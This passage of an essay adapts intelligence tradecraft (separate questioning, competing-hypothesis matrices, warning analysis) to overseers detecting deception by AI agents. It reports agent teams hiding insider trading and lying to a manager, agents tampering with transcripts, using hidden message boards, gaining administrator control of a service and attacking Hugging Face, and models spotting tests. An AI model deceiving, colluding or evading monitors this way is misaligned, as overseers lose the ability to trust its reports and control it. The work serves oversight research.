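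Vrij, a psychologist, and several colleagues tested this in 2009. They interviewed pairs of people separately about a lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there and others only pretended to. The liars coped with the questions they could expect, but their answers matched less well when the interviewers asked about the restaurant's layout or told them to draw it. By comparing answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the pairs.

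People who lie for an experiment may behave differently from people who lie for their own benefit. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that experimental subjects are usually inexperienced liars, lie because the experimenter asked them to, and gain nothing by it. Liars can also surround a lie with true material, a difficulty that Vrij, Granhag and Porter discuss in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*. A pair who had lunch at the restaurant on a different day could draw it accurately. Similarly, five agents that ran a test and misreported only its result could truthfully answer any question about how they ran it.

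Copies of one model pose another problem because they may invent the same details. Suppose an overseer asks two agents three unexpected questions, and honest agents give matching answers to each question 95% of the time. The table compares them with human liars, who each choose at random among four plausible answers, and with lying copies, which choose the same invented answer 80% of the time. All these figures are assumptions, as is the independence of answers to different questions.

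| Pair | Chance of matching on all three | What a full match is worth | What any mismatch is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 86% | – | – |
| Human liars | 1.6% | 55 to 1 for honesty | 6.9 to 1 for deception |
| Lying copies of one model | 51% | 1.7 to 1 for honesty | 3.4 to 1 for deception |

Matching answers from copies of the same model are very weak evidence that the answers are true. The overseer can instead ask for a detail the copies could learn only by doing the work, such as how many of the 4,000 test cases took longer than a second. Two copies that never ran the tests are unlikely to invent the same number. The overseer can also check the number against a log, so even one agent's answer is useful.

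The agents must not be able to confer, directly or through a shared file. An overseer can go further than Daniel and question saved copies of the agents without the originals knowing. It can put the same question to twenty copies of one agent, each unaware of the others. If the answers differ, the agent may be inventing them or may be honestly unsure. If they agree, the agent may be telling the truth or repeating a prepared story. *AI Deception*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, lists cross-examination and consistency tests among the methods for detecting deception, but warns that models may learn to evade such tools.

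### Teams that kept lying to their manager

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to a direct question after doing something wrong. The agents manage investments for a fictional firm. Public analysis suggests holding a certain company's shares, but a colleague passes on a secret tip that a merger is about to raise the share price. Trading on the tip would be illegal. The agents decide whether to buy, then tell their manager, Amy, what information they used. If they trade on the tip and conceal it, Amy asks whether they knew about the merger beforehand.

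In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and wrote the report. The researchers tested seven models with four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team, for 14,000 runs of each kind.

Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did in 68.2%. Single agents traded, hid the reason and kept up the deception when asked in 31.0% of all their runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. In the harshest condition, which threatened the firm with layoffs and closure and the agents with possible deletion, the figures were 36% for single agents and 87% for teams.

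Teams sustained deception more often almost entirely because they were much more likely to trade on the tip. Single agents that traded on it concealed this in 90.8% of cases, and teams in 91.4%. After a deceptive report, 96.5% of single agents and 99.8% of teams also deceived Amy when she asked. If teams had traded only as often as single agents but behaved the same way afterwards, their overall rate of sustained deception would have been about 32%, almost the same as for single agents.

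The average for the other three sets of instructions is still 86%, so the 87% isn't explained by the ruthless instructions, which encourage the agents to "cheat, lie, deceive". When instructed to be honest and obey the law, single agents kept up a deception in 9% of runs under the harshest pressure, and teams did so in 80%.

It is less clear why teams traded more, because they differed in more than size. Maya's job included passing on relevant private information, so the tip arrived as part of a colleague's work, which may have made it easier for the others to use. Results were similar when all three agents discussed the decision together (78%, versus 85% when they worked in sequence), but only one model was tested this way. All seven models are also well behind today's leading ones.

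The experiment is a poor test of separate questioning. Amy asks one obvious question, and in the published examples the team confers before answering. In one, Maya advises the others to "deny, deny, deny", and Noah and Elena then give Amy matching denials. In another, the agents agree to say that they made their decisions only after the merger became public. Amy could disprove that by looking up the time of the trade, without asking any more questions.

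### Training agents to admit what they did

Onyame and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest with a method they call PACT. They first trained each model on 10,000 general examples of honesty, in which a model discloses harmful instructions or admits to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers to about 9,800 further prompts. A smaller model from the same family, already trained for honesty, acts as its teacher. At each step, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

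D = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the larger model gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose Amy has asked her question and the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". If the model gives "no" 90% and the teacher gives it 10%, D is 1.76. If training brings the model down to 20%, D falls to 0.04. The model therefore gets corrections on answers it would itself have written, which a fixed set of good examples can't provide.

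The table shows how often the agents sustained a deception, as a share of all runs.

| Condition | Before training | After honesty examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents, all conditions | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams, all conditions | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams, harshest pressure | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| Teams, harshest pressure, ethical instructions | 80% | 12% | 3% |

Most of the fall from 80% to 3% came from the honesty examples alone, and the result applies only with ethical instructions. Under the same pressure, with any of the other three sets of instructions, teams still sustained a deception in 35% to 37% of runs after PACT.

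With one model under the harshest pressure, doubling the number of honesty examples reduced sustained deception by teams only from 28% to 26%, while PACT reduced it to 7%, so the second stage did more than supply extra data. However, PACT made one of the seven models slightly worse in teams than the honesty examples alone had. The models kept most of their ability on three standard tests, losing at most 3.2 percentage points.

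Training also made follow-up questions more useful. After PACT, about a quarter of the teams that wrote a deceptive report under the harshest pressure told Amy the truth when she asked, compared with almost none before training. An overseer still shouldn't count on getting a confession, because the other three quarters kept lying. The researchers tested this only in simulated trading, so honest answers there don't guarantee honesty about software.

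### Tests that spy services could not run

An overseer that has saved an AI agent's state and surroundings can come close to rerunning a past decision under different conditions. SOE could not return Lauwers to the moment before a transmission and see what he would do if nobody was standing beside him.

**Rerunning an agent.** The overseer restores the agent to the point just before its report, changes one detail and lets it continue. For example, the overseer could tell only some copies that someone will compare the report with the test log. If those copies admit that the test failed and the others don't, the agent probably had access to the truth and was responding to the chance of being caught. Changing the reward instead would test for the signs of deception that Chen and colleagues describe.

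One rerun proves little because a model's choices are partly random. If an agent would lie in 5% of runs from a certain point, 20 reruns have a 64% chance of catching at least one lie, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. Reruns show what the agent tends to do, but not what it did the first time. They also require the same surroundings, including messages from other agents, and the same model. The July investigators did not have access to that model.

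An overseer can run the same job without one of the agents, or replace that agent with one it has more reason to trust. If the false report disappears, the agent that was removed contributed something necessary to it, but may not be the one that lied. In the trading team, for example, Elena wrote the report to Amy, but the team might never have received the tip without Maya.

This test can also miss a plot. If two agents each know the false story and either can pass it on, removing one of them changes nothing. The overseer would have to remove both, and even a team of five has ten possible pairs. A group of 1,200 agents has more than 700,000, so the overseer can test only a few and needs other evidence, such as records of who messaged whom, to choose which.

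**Comparing an account with independent records.** Spy services also checked accounts this way, but they rarely had records of everything a spy touched. An overseer of AI agents may have logs of each file an agent opened and each program it ran. It is best to decide what to look for in them before reading the agents' explanation. *Midway Revisited*, by Stech and Elsaesser, describes a partly automated method for listing the evidence a deceiver would have to hide and the target would have to find. Its example uses hindsight to work out what the Japanese could have detected in the Battle of Midway in 1942, where American deception helped conceal the aircraft carriers that ambushed their fleet.

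For the five agents, such a list might include output files, computing time, and the errors a real test should report on a version of the software with known faults. But even unaltered records may not cover what matters, since a log can prove that an agent opened the flawed file but not that it understood the flaw.

**Setting tasks with known answers.** Spy services sometimes tested a source by asking about something the service already knew, but each question risked revealing the service's suspicion. An overseer can hide a known flaw in a copy of the software and send it to the agents as ordinary work, as often as needed. If all five agents report that this copy is safe, their reports that the real software is safe deserve less trust.

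That result alone doesn't distinguish lying from poor work. The overseer should also give the task to isolated copies with nothing to gain from a false report. If the copies find the flaw 90% of the time and the team reports it 20% of the time, lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference. The team may have agreed to hide the flaw, or it may have divided the work badly, so the overseer still needs to read its transcripts.

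The greater difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the best model they tried distinguished test transcripts from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

An overseer can make tests harder to recognise by using real past jobs whose flaws were discovered later, because nothing in them is artificial. But a model's training data may describe those flaws, so the jobs should be recent or unpublished. The overseer also can't rely on agents to say when they suspect a test. If agents that would lie in 10% of real jobs recognise 70% of tests and behave honestly in those, they will lie in only 3% of tests.

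## Weighing deception against other explanations with structured techniques

Tests and separate questioning often leave an overseer with conflicting evidence. For example, a log may be missing even though a rerun went well and the agents agree on most details. People tend to choose the explanation that seems most plausible and then look for support for it. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst instead lists rival explanations and judges each by the evidence against it.

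Heuer developed ACH after a long dispute inside the CIA over whether the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko was a genuine defector. Bruce recalls in the CIA obituary *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer first found a thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, but later thought the case for him was better. Heuer wondered how two opposite arguments could both be so convincing, and decided that both sides had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited their conclusion.

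### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer published the technique in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the work into eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who disagree with one another.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include absences, meaning things that ought to be there if a hypothesis is true.
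3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove any evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against each.
6. Test how far the ranking depends on one or two items, and what would happen if those were wrong or planted.
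7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

The third and fourth steps matter most because they identify evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Reading across a row of the matrix shows whether an item of evidence fits several hypotheses, which an analyst can miss by reading only down the column for a favourite one.

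Heuer also distinguishes disproved hypotheses from unproven ones. He applies this distinction especially to deception, because a well-planned deception would leave little evidence in plain view. An analyst shouldn't reject the possibility of deception before searching for it properly.

The wording of the question matters before the analysis begins. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a set of extracts from a handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, warns against questions that assume their own answer, such as "Where are Iraq's weapons of mass destruction?" An overseer who asks which agents colluded likewise assumes that some did, which rules out every innocent explanation.

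### The staged fire at Rabta

In March 1990, American intelligence reported that a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta had burned. An analyst who had taken the CIA's course on deception, which Heuer helped to create, then reviewed the evidence using ACH. According to Bruce, there had been no fire and the plant was still producing weapons. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to the scene.

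Bruce doesn't reproduce the analyst's matrix, but one would help here. Smoke, scorched walls and ambulances would appear whether the fire was real or staged, so the analyst removes them in the fourth step. The analyst then has to look for effects that a serious fire would almost certainly have, such as structural damage or a halt in production.

This is the best-known success for ACH, but it's weak evidence that the technique was responsible for the discovery. The CIA's two published accounts are both by Bruce, who helped set up the course. They also don't match closely on timing. In one, the discovery came shortly after the course first ran, but that was in 1985, five years before the fire. The analyst also drew on several kinds of intelligence and had just been taught to consider deception, and either of those might have been enough without a matrix.

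### Five clean reports and one missing log

Suppose the five agents checking the software each run a security test and report a clean result. Four logs show complete tests, but the fifth agent's log is missing. Billing records that no agent can alter show that each agent used about as much computing time as a full test needs. A search for messages between the agents finds none.

The overseer considers four explanations:

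- **Honest success:** the tests ran, the software is safe, and the log was lost by accident.
- **Shared error:** the tests ran and the log was lost by accident, but the testing tool misses a flaw.
- **Lone cheating:** the fifth agent's test broke down and it invented a result, while the other four tested honestly.
- **Coordinated deception:** all five found a flaw and agreed to hide it.

*A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook, marks evidence as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or neutral. A first attempt at the matrix might look like this:

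| Evidence | Honest success | Shared error | Lone cheating | Coordinated deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reports of a clean result | C | C | C | C |
| Similar wording in all five | C | C | C | C |
| One log missing | I | I | C | C |
| Four logs showing complete, clean tests | C | C | C | I |
| Full computing time for all five | C | C | I | C |
| No messages between agents | C | C | C | I |

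The first two rows fit every explanation, so the overseer deletes them, even though they make the case for releasing the software look so strong. In the remaining rows, coordinated deception has two marks against it and each other explanation has one. Some marks are more serious than others. Logs sometimes get lost, so the missing log counts only a little against honest success, while the computing time counts heavily against the explanation that a fifth agent's test broke down early.

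A key assumptions check is useful here. The overseer writes down what has to be true for each mark to hold, and asks how anyone would know if it weren't. Both marks against coordinated deception depend on assumptions. One is that agents can't alter the logs, but the July agents put false entries in their transcripts. The other is that agents with a plan would send messages about it, but copies of one model might read the plan from a file or not need one. If both assumptions fail, nothing in the matrix counts against coordinated deception, and it becomes the best of the four explanations by Heuer's rule.

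Accepting that result would be a mistake. Ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them works well when each one makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The hypothesis of a sufficiently skilful deception can fit almost any evidence, so it will tend to survive elimination whether or not it's true.

Devil's advocacy is a partial safeguard. One person builds the strongest case against whatever the team believes, which may be that the agents are honest or, after a scare, that they are plotting. But colleagues can easily discount someone who is arguing an assigned position. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than appointed advocates did.

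### Adding base rates

Stech and Elsaesser warn that ordinary ACH can make analysts easier to deceive, because it encourages them to ask how well the evidence fits a hypothesis without asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. Their example is krypton gas in a country that may have a secret nuclear programme. (They treat krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment. It is a sign of reprocessing spent fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) Krypton also has innocent uses, such as testing pipelines for leaks, and a country could release some on purpose to frighten its neighbours.

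Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the country has a programme, and a 90% chance of detecting krypton if it does. If the chance of detecting krypton without a programme is only 5%, a detection raises the probability of a programme to 67%. In a country full of pipelines, where the chance of detecting krypton without a programme is 50%, a detection raises the probability only to 17%.

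Stech and Elsaesser's version, ACH-CD, makes two changes. First, the list of hypotheses must include denial and deception, along with an "other" category for explanations nobody has thought of. Second, for each item of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and if the hypothesis were false. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the item supports or counts against the hypothesis.

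The overseer can do a similar calculation for the five agents. The overseer might make the starting estimates below after reading the reports but before checking the records. For each explanation, the overseer multiplies the starting estimate by the two probabilities, then scales the four products to add up to 100%. The calculation leaves out the four logs and the lack of messages because they are weak evidence if agents can falsify logs and coordinate without messages.

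| Explanation | Starting estimate | Chance of one missing log | Chance of full computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 70% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Shared error | 20% | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Lone cheating | 8% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Coordinated deception | 2% | 30% | 100% | 6% |

The probability of coordinated deception has tripled, but only to 6%. The chance that the software has a flaw is 26%, and most of that comes from shared error. An overseer preoccupied with catching a plot could easily neglect shared error, the more likely reason not to release the software.

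The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the overseer had put coordinated deception at 20% and reduced the other explanations in proportion, the same evidence would have raised it to 44%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for coordinated deception by AI agents, so the overseer should try several starting estimates and see whether the decision changes. Here it probably doesn't, since a 26% chance of a flaw is reason enough to test further.

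The next step is to choose checks whose results would differ between the explanations:

| New check | Honest success | Shared error | Lone cheating | Coordinated deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the software with a different tool | No flaw | Flaw | No flaw | Flaw |
| Have isolated copies, with nothing to gain, repeat the original test | No flaw | No flaw | No flaw | Flaw |
| Compare the logs with a backup that agents can't alter | They match | They match | The fifth test broke down | Entries have changed |

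The different tool comes first because it bears directly on whether to release the software. If it finds a flaw, the isolated copies help to tell whether the original agents overlooked the flaw or hid it. The backup then distinguishes honest success from cheating by a single agent. In a real case, the tool might be faulty and the fifth agent might also have cheated, or only two of the five might be part of a plan. The five agents might also have hidden the flaw separately, each for its own reasons, so even if two checks found a flaw, that wouldn't prove the agents coordinated.

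### One bad source or a planned deception

Stech and Elsaesser also distinguish "local" deception, which affects one source, from "global" deception, which affects many. A spy who invents a report to earn more money is an example of the first, and an enemy's deception plan is an example of the second. A single report may look the same in both cases, just as one photograph may not show whether fog or a smokescreen hid the target. Over time, though, a planned deception, unlike unrelated faults, should distort many sources in a consistent direction.

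This is roughly the difference between lone cheating and coordinated deception. But honest copies of one model can also err in a consistent direction, so the overseer still has to compare the pattern with the errors of isolated copies.

Stech and Elsaesser's main example is the Battle of Midway in June 1942, where the Japanese expected to surprise the American fleet by invading the island. Japanese planners had considered that American carriers might be waiting for them, and the possibility came up in their exercises. But they considered and dismissed such possibilities one at a time, and never compared all the evidence with all the hypotheses.

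Stech and Elsaesser drew up the matrix that the Japanese planners could have made. In ordinary ACH, nine items counted against the hypothesis behind their plan, that the Americans would be surprised and then respond. Seven counted against an ambush and six against no American response. Heuer's rule favours the hypothesis with the fewest items against it, so it would have wrongly favoured no response. With ACH-CD, the count against no response rose to eight and the others stayed the same, so the ambush came first, but only by one item.

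A Bayesian network, a program that combines the probabilities of linked events, gave a much more dramatic result, raising the chance of an ambush from 9% to 98% once it had all the evidence available on the eve of the battle. The evidence therefore favoured an ambush over the Japanese plan's hypothesis by more than 380 to 1. But Stech and Elsaesser chose the starting estimates and the probabilities themselves, more than sixty years after the battle. Their reconstruction is good evidence that the Japanese had reasons to doubt their plan, but much weaker evidence that analysts in 1942 would have got anywhere near 98%.

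They also suggest that the Japanese could have tested whether the carriers were still in the southwest Pacific, as American radio traffic made it seem. A feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have revealed that the carriers had left.

Stech and Elsaesser point out that a capable opponent planning a deception can use ACH-CD's list of telling evidence to decide what to hide and what to fake. An overseer therefore shouldn't leave a completed matrix where the agents can read it.

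### Checklists for deception

Heuer and Pherson's handbook also has four checklists for deciding how seriously to take the possibility of deception. *Deception Detection*, The Mind Collection's guide to the checklists, credits them to Pherson and recommends using them when the stakes are high, the timing is suspicious, the source has deceived before, a decision depends on a single piece of information, or the suspected deceiver could find out how the target reacted. The table adapts their questions for an overseer and applies them to the July incident.

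| Checklist | Questions for the overseer | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | What would the agents gain? Which channels can they use? What would it cost them, and can they see our reaction? | They wanted to pass impossible tasks, could tamper with their own transcripts and sent volunteers to learn about the scorer. |
| Past practice | Have these agents, or similar ones, done this before? Have their circumstances changed? | Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. |
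| Manipulability of sources | Why do we trust this source? Could the agents control or alter it? | At least 96 transcripts contained false entries. |
| Evaluation of evidence | Does the critical evidence check out? Do other sources support it? Is anything missing? | The false entries were crude, and the agents' reasoning gave them away. |

The first three checklists mostly establish that deception is possible. Almost any AI agent that writes its own report has a motive, an opportunity and the means to mislead, so a "yes" to those questions does little to distinguish dishonest agents from honest ones. A "no" is more informative because it can rule out one way of deceiving, as when an agent could not have altered a log. Only the fourth checklist directly addresses whether deception has taken place.

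The Mind Collection applies the checklists to an astronaut in the film *Interstellar* who sends home false data. The writer, who already knew how the film ends, finds that the astronaut has a motive, the means and no one to check his claims, but finds no direct evidence against him.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends rating a source separately from its information, because an excellent source may pass on something it heard third-hand. An AI agent with a perfect record can likewise repeat a result that another agent made up. The primer also advises analysts to consider deception while they check sources and information, instead of in a separate review.

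*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* suggests adding questions about organisation to an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Intruders can falsify the traces they leave on a computer, but it's harder to disguise how much organisation an attack needed. If supposed amateurs keep up a long campaign against carefully chosen targets and make no money from it, a government is probably behind them. Copies of one AI model can act alike with very little organisation, so these questions help mainly with deceptions that require a division of labour or a changing story.

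### What the trials found

Heuer's chapter calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but the main controlled trials came later and were mostly disappointing.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) reports a study in which 24 people judged rival explanations for an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. Participants tended to weigh the evidence in favour of the explanation they already preferred. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias, but only among those without professional experience as analysts. Participants were divided by both method and experience, so the groups were tiny and the difference between them may not be reliable.

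Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a larger test in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common various characteristics were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. Half of the analysts had recently been trained in ACH and used it for the task. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts who used no set method.

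Two simple arithmetic steps helped far more, together reducing the average error by 61%. The researchers first corrected each analyst's estimates so that they added up to 100%. For example, estimates of 40%, 30%, 30% and 20% add up to 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. They then averaged the corrected estimates of different analysts.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) used analysts' written notes to examine how they worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Like the 2018 paper, this study had fifty analysts randomly assigned to use ACH or not. They were apparently the same people, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent failures of ACH.

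Whitesmith used an intelligence scenario to test whether ACH reduced confirmation bias and the tendency to give information more or less weight depending on when it arrives. ACH made no significant difference to the share of people who showed either bias. The results appear in a 2019 article and a book, *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020).

The most relevant trial for coordinated deception may be one by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020). They compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem, in which people estimate the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, much as in ACH-CD. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence. Five reports from copies of one model are correlated, so an overseer should give them a single row in the matrix and work out separately how much weight to give their agreement.

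### What defenders say, and what use remains

Bruce maintains that using structured techniques has "proven its worth in adding rigor and mitigating cognitive bias". He cites a 2016 RAND study he co-authored, which compared a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. That is a benefit, but considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make reports right more often.

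Defenders of ACH can also object to the trials. Estimating which tribe a man belongs to is a short probability exercise with a fixed list of answers, whereas real analysts often fail because they never thought of the right hypothesis. The CIA handbook describes ACH as most effective with a small team, but the fifty analysts worked alone. They also skipped steps, so their results may reflect poor training more than a poor technique. The task involved no deceiver, so it didn't test the purpose for which the CIA first taught ACH.

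These are fair objections, except perhaps the one about skipped steps. If trained analysts don't follow a procedure in an experiment, they probably won't follow it under a deadline either. The other objections limit what we can conclude from the trials, but they aren't evidence that ACH works. Its defenders' evidence is mainly Rabta and their own experience.

An overseer can still use ACH for purposes that the trials don't call into question. It helps the overseer consider both shared error and coordinated deception, notice that the most reassuring evidence fits every explanation, and choose the next check. It also leaves a record, so someone else can find the assumption that turned out to be wrong. The overseer shouldn't estimate probabilities by counting marks in the matrix. Averaging separate estimates from several people has better support. Heuer and Pherson's handbook likewise cites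 research in which combining forecasts from different methods and sources improved accuracy.

Language models could fill in these matrices for thousands of groups of agents, which no human team could do. But the trials tested people, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would do it. Boredom shouldn't make a model skip steps, but the model may favour the agents it is reading about, as the July investigators' model often did. Averaging estimates from several copies of a model would also help less than averaging estimates from different people.

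Overseers can test the matrix more easily than intelligence services could. They can take past runs in which the truth is known, including honest runs with missing logs, and have a monitor judge half with a matrix and half without. If the matrix doesn't reduce wrong verdicts, they can keep it as a record of the reasoning and use other checks to reach the verdict.

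## Why warnings were seen and not acted on

An overseer can judge the evidence well and still fail to stop a deception in time. A warning has to get through four steps, usually in the hands of different people:

- **Noticing:** a person or a monitor picks up a sign of trouble.
- **Connecting:** somebody puts it together with other signs and works out what they mean.
- **Reporting upward:** the conclusion reaches people with the power to act on it.
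- **Acting:** those people do enough about it, soon enough.

If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of warnings get through (0.8⁴). A monitor that noticed everything would raise that to 51%. In Israel in 1973 and at OpenAI in 2026, people noticed many of the warning signs, and much of the failure happened in the later steps.

### Israel before the Yom Kippur War

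On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel had a small standing army and relied on reservists, who needed about two days to mobilise. Its military intelligence service had promised the generals at least that much warning, but they got about ten hours.

In the week before the attack, Israeli soldiers and air reconnaissance detected Egypt moving bridging equipment and a great deal of artillery up to the canal. On 4 and 5 October, Israeli intelligence learned that the families of Soviet advisers were suddenly leaving Egypt and Syria.

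Israeli military intelligence interpreted the warnings using an assumption that Israelis later called "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good evidence had supported this, some of it from Ashraf Marwan, who spied for Israel and was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. President Sadat dropped the condition in October 1972, but the Israeli analysts went on assuming it.

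They therefore needed other explanations for what they saw, and these were easy to find. Egypt announced an exercise, and it had held so many that another one seemed unremarkable. The Syrian build-up could have been a precaution, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September.

Analysts who are too sure of an assumption can see strong evidence against it and still barely doubt it. Suppose an analyst trusts the Concept so much that they put the chance of war at 1 in 10,000. Signs that are 100 times more likely before an attack than before an exercise raise this to only 1%. If the analyst instead allows a 10% chance that the Concept is out of date, and a 20% chance of war if it is, the chance of war starts at about 2% and the same signs raise it to 67%. Analysts would probably have gained more from asking how the Concept might have gone wrong than from another photograph.

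The analysts had become more confident because of a false alarm that May. Egypt had seemed to be preparing for war, but General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely. The chief of staff, General David Elazar, took precautions anyway, which cost millions of dollars, and no attack came. Egypt may have planned an attack and then postponed it, as attackers did before some of the surprises that Whaley counted. But in Israel the episode made Zeira look right and the precautions look wasteful.

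In October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at the command facing Egypt, wrote two reports arguing that Egypt's exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on to headquarters. Headquarters had its own evidence, and on 5 October its analysts listed the signs of an Egyptian offensive at length but concluded that the probability of war was low.

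In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Elazar was also falsely reassured by silence from secret listening devices in Egypt. Elazar believed the devices were switched on, but according to Bar-Joseph, Zeira had kept them off for most of the crisis. An overseer of AI agents should likewise find out which monitors are running before taking reassurance from their silence.

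At about four in the morning on 6 October, word arrived from Marwan that the war would start that day. Elazar wanted to call up the reserves in full and strike first. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, favoured a smaller call-up. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up but not a first strike, and by then several of the hours left to prepare had passed.

A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, issued its first findings in April 1974. It blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept, for promising a warning without a sound basis, and for misjudging the many signs in the last days before the war. It recommended removing Zeira and Elazar but found that Meir and Dayan bore no direct responsibility. Many Israelis thought this was too lenient with the politicians, and Meir resigned within days.

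The dispute was partly about which step had failed. The commission attributed most of the failure to the connecting step, which was the analysts' job. But the ministers and generals also knew that two armies had massed on Israel's borders, and they could have called up some reservists without being sure that war was coming.

### Why Grabo thought counting signs was not enough

Cynthia Grabo worked on warning for American intelligence for about three decades. She wrote *Anticipating Surprise* as a classified manual in the early 1970s, and a shortened version appeared in 2002. Warning analysts kept lists of indicators, such as cancelled leave or troops moving to a border, and checked off the ones they saw. Grabo found the lists useful, but she argued that analysts can't reach a warning just by adding up indicators, because a warning is a judgement about what an opponent intends to do.

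Many signs that are common before both attacks and exercises can be weaker evidence of an attack than one sign that is rare before exercises. Suppose, for illustration, that ten signs each appear before 90% of attacks and 80% of exercises. Even if the signs are independent, seeing all ten multiplies the odds of an attack rather than an exercise by only 3.2. A single sign that appears before 30% of attacks and 1% of exercises would multiply those odds by 30. The departure of the Soviet families was probably a sign of this second kind, because an exercise is no reason to fly families home.

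Grabo also thought that a majority of analysts could easily be wrong. In her view, an analyst who doesn't convince a decision-maker has not given a warning, and by that standard Siman-Tov never gave one.

Her view creates a practical problem because nobody can prove a judgement about intentions until the attack comes, so a busy manager can always dismiss it as one person's opinion. Deception is especially easy to dismiss. Bruce notes that Grabo thought analysts paid it little attention largely because it is so rare. An overseer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which signs must go to which people, regardless of what the person who sees them thinks.

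### What OpenAI saw between May and July 2026

OpenAI had signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before it stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, an internal service for distributing software packages. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, and the last column is an interpretation.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did | Where the warning failed |
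|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI describes no response. | Connecting or reporting upward |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. | Acting, and probably reporting upward |
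| 4–5 July | Artifactory stopped working. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the known routes in. | Connecting and reporting upward |
| 7 July | The service was running again. | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. | Acting, on an incomplete picture |
| 8–18 July | OpenAI did not realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. | The evaluations continued. | Noticing |
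| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity. | Responders began stopping the tests. | The warning got through, but late |

OpenAI has not said whether the team that noticed the activity in May understood its importance or told anybody else. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, apparently the one that later led the attack. OpenAI confirms that the agents trained while the board and the internet access were available. If OpenAI had closed both in May, the model might not have learned to use them.

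The responders of 27 June came closest to seeing the whole problem. They knew that agents in a particular evaluation were using Artifactory both to communicate and to move through the network. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasoning, but they may have thought this was harmless because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which scanning a network could look like part of the work. Israeli analysts could similarly dismiss warning signs as part of the Egyptian exercise.

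On 5 July the responders acted quickly but on the wrong problem. Those in charge did not know about the message board. They repaired the weaknesses in Artifactory without asking why so many agents had been exploiting them, and resumed the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

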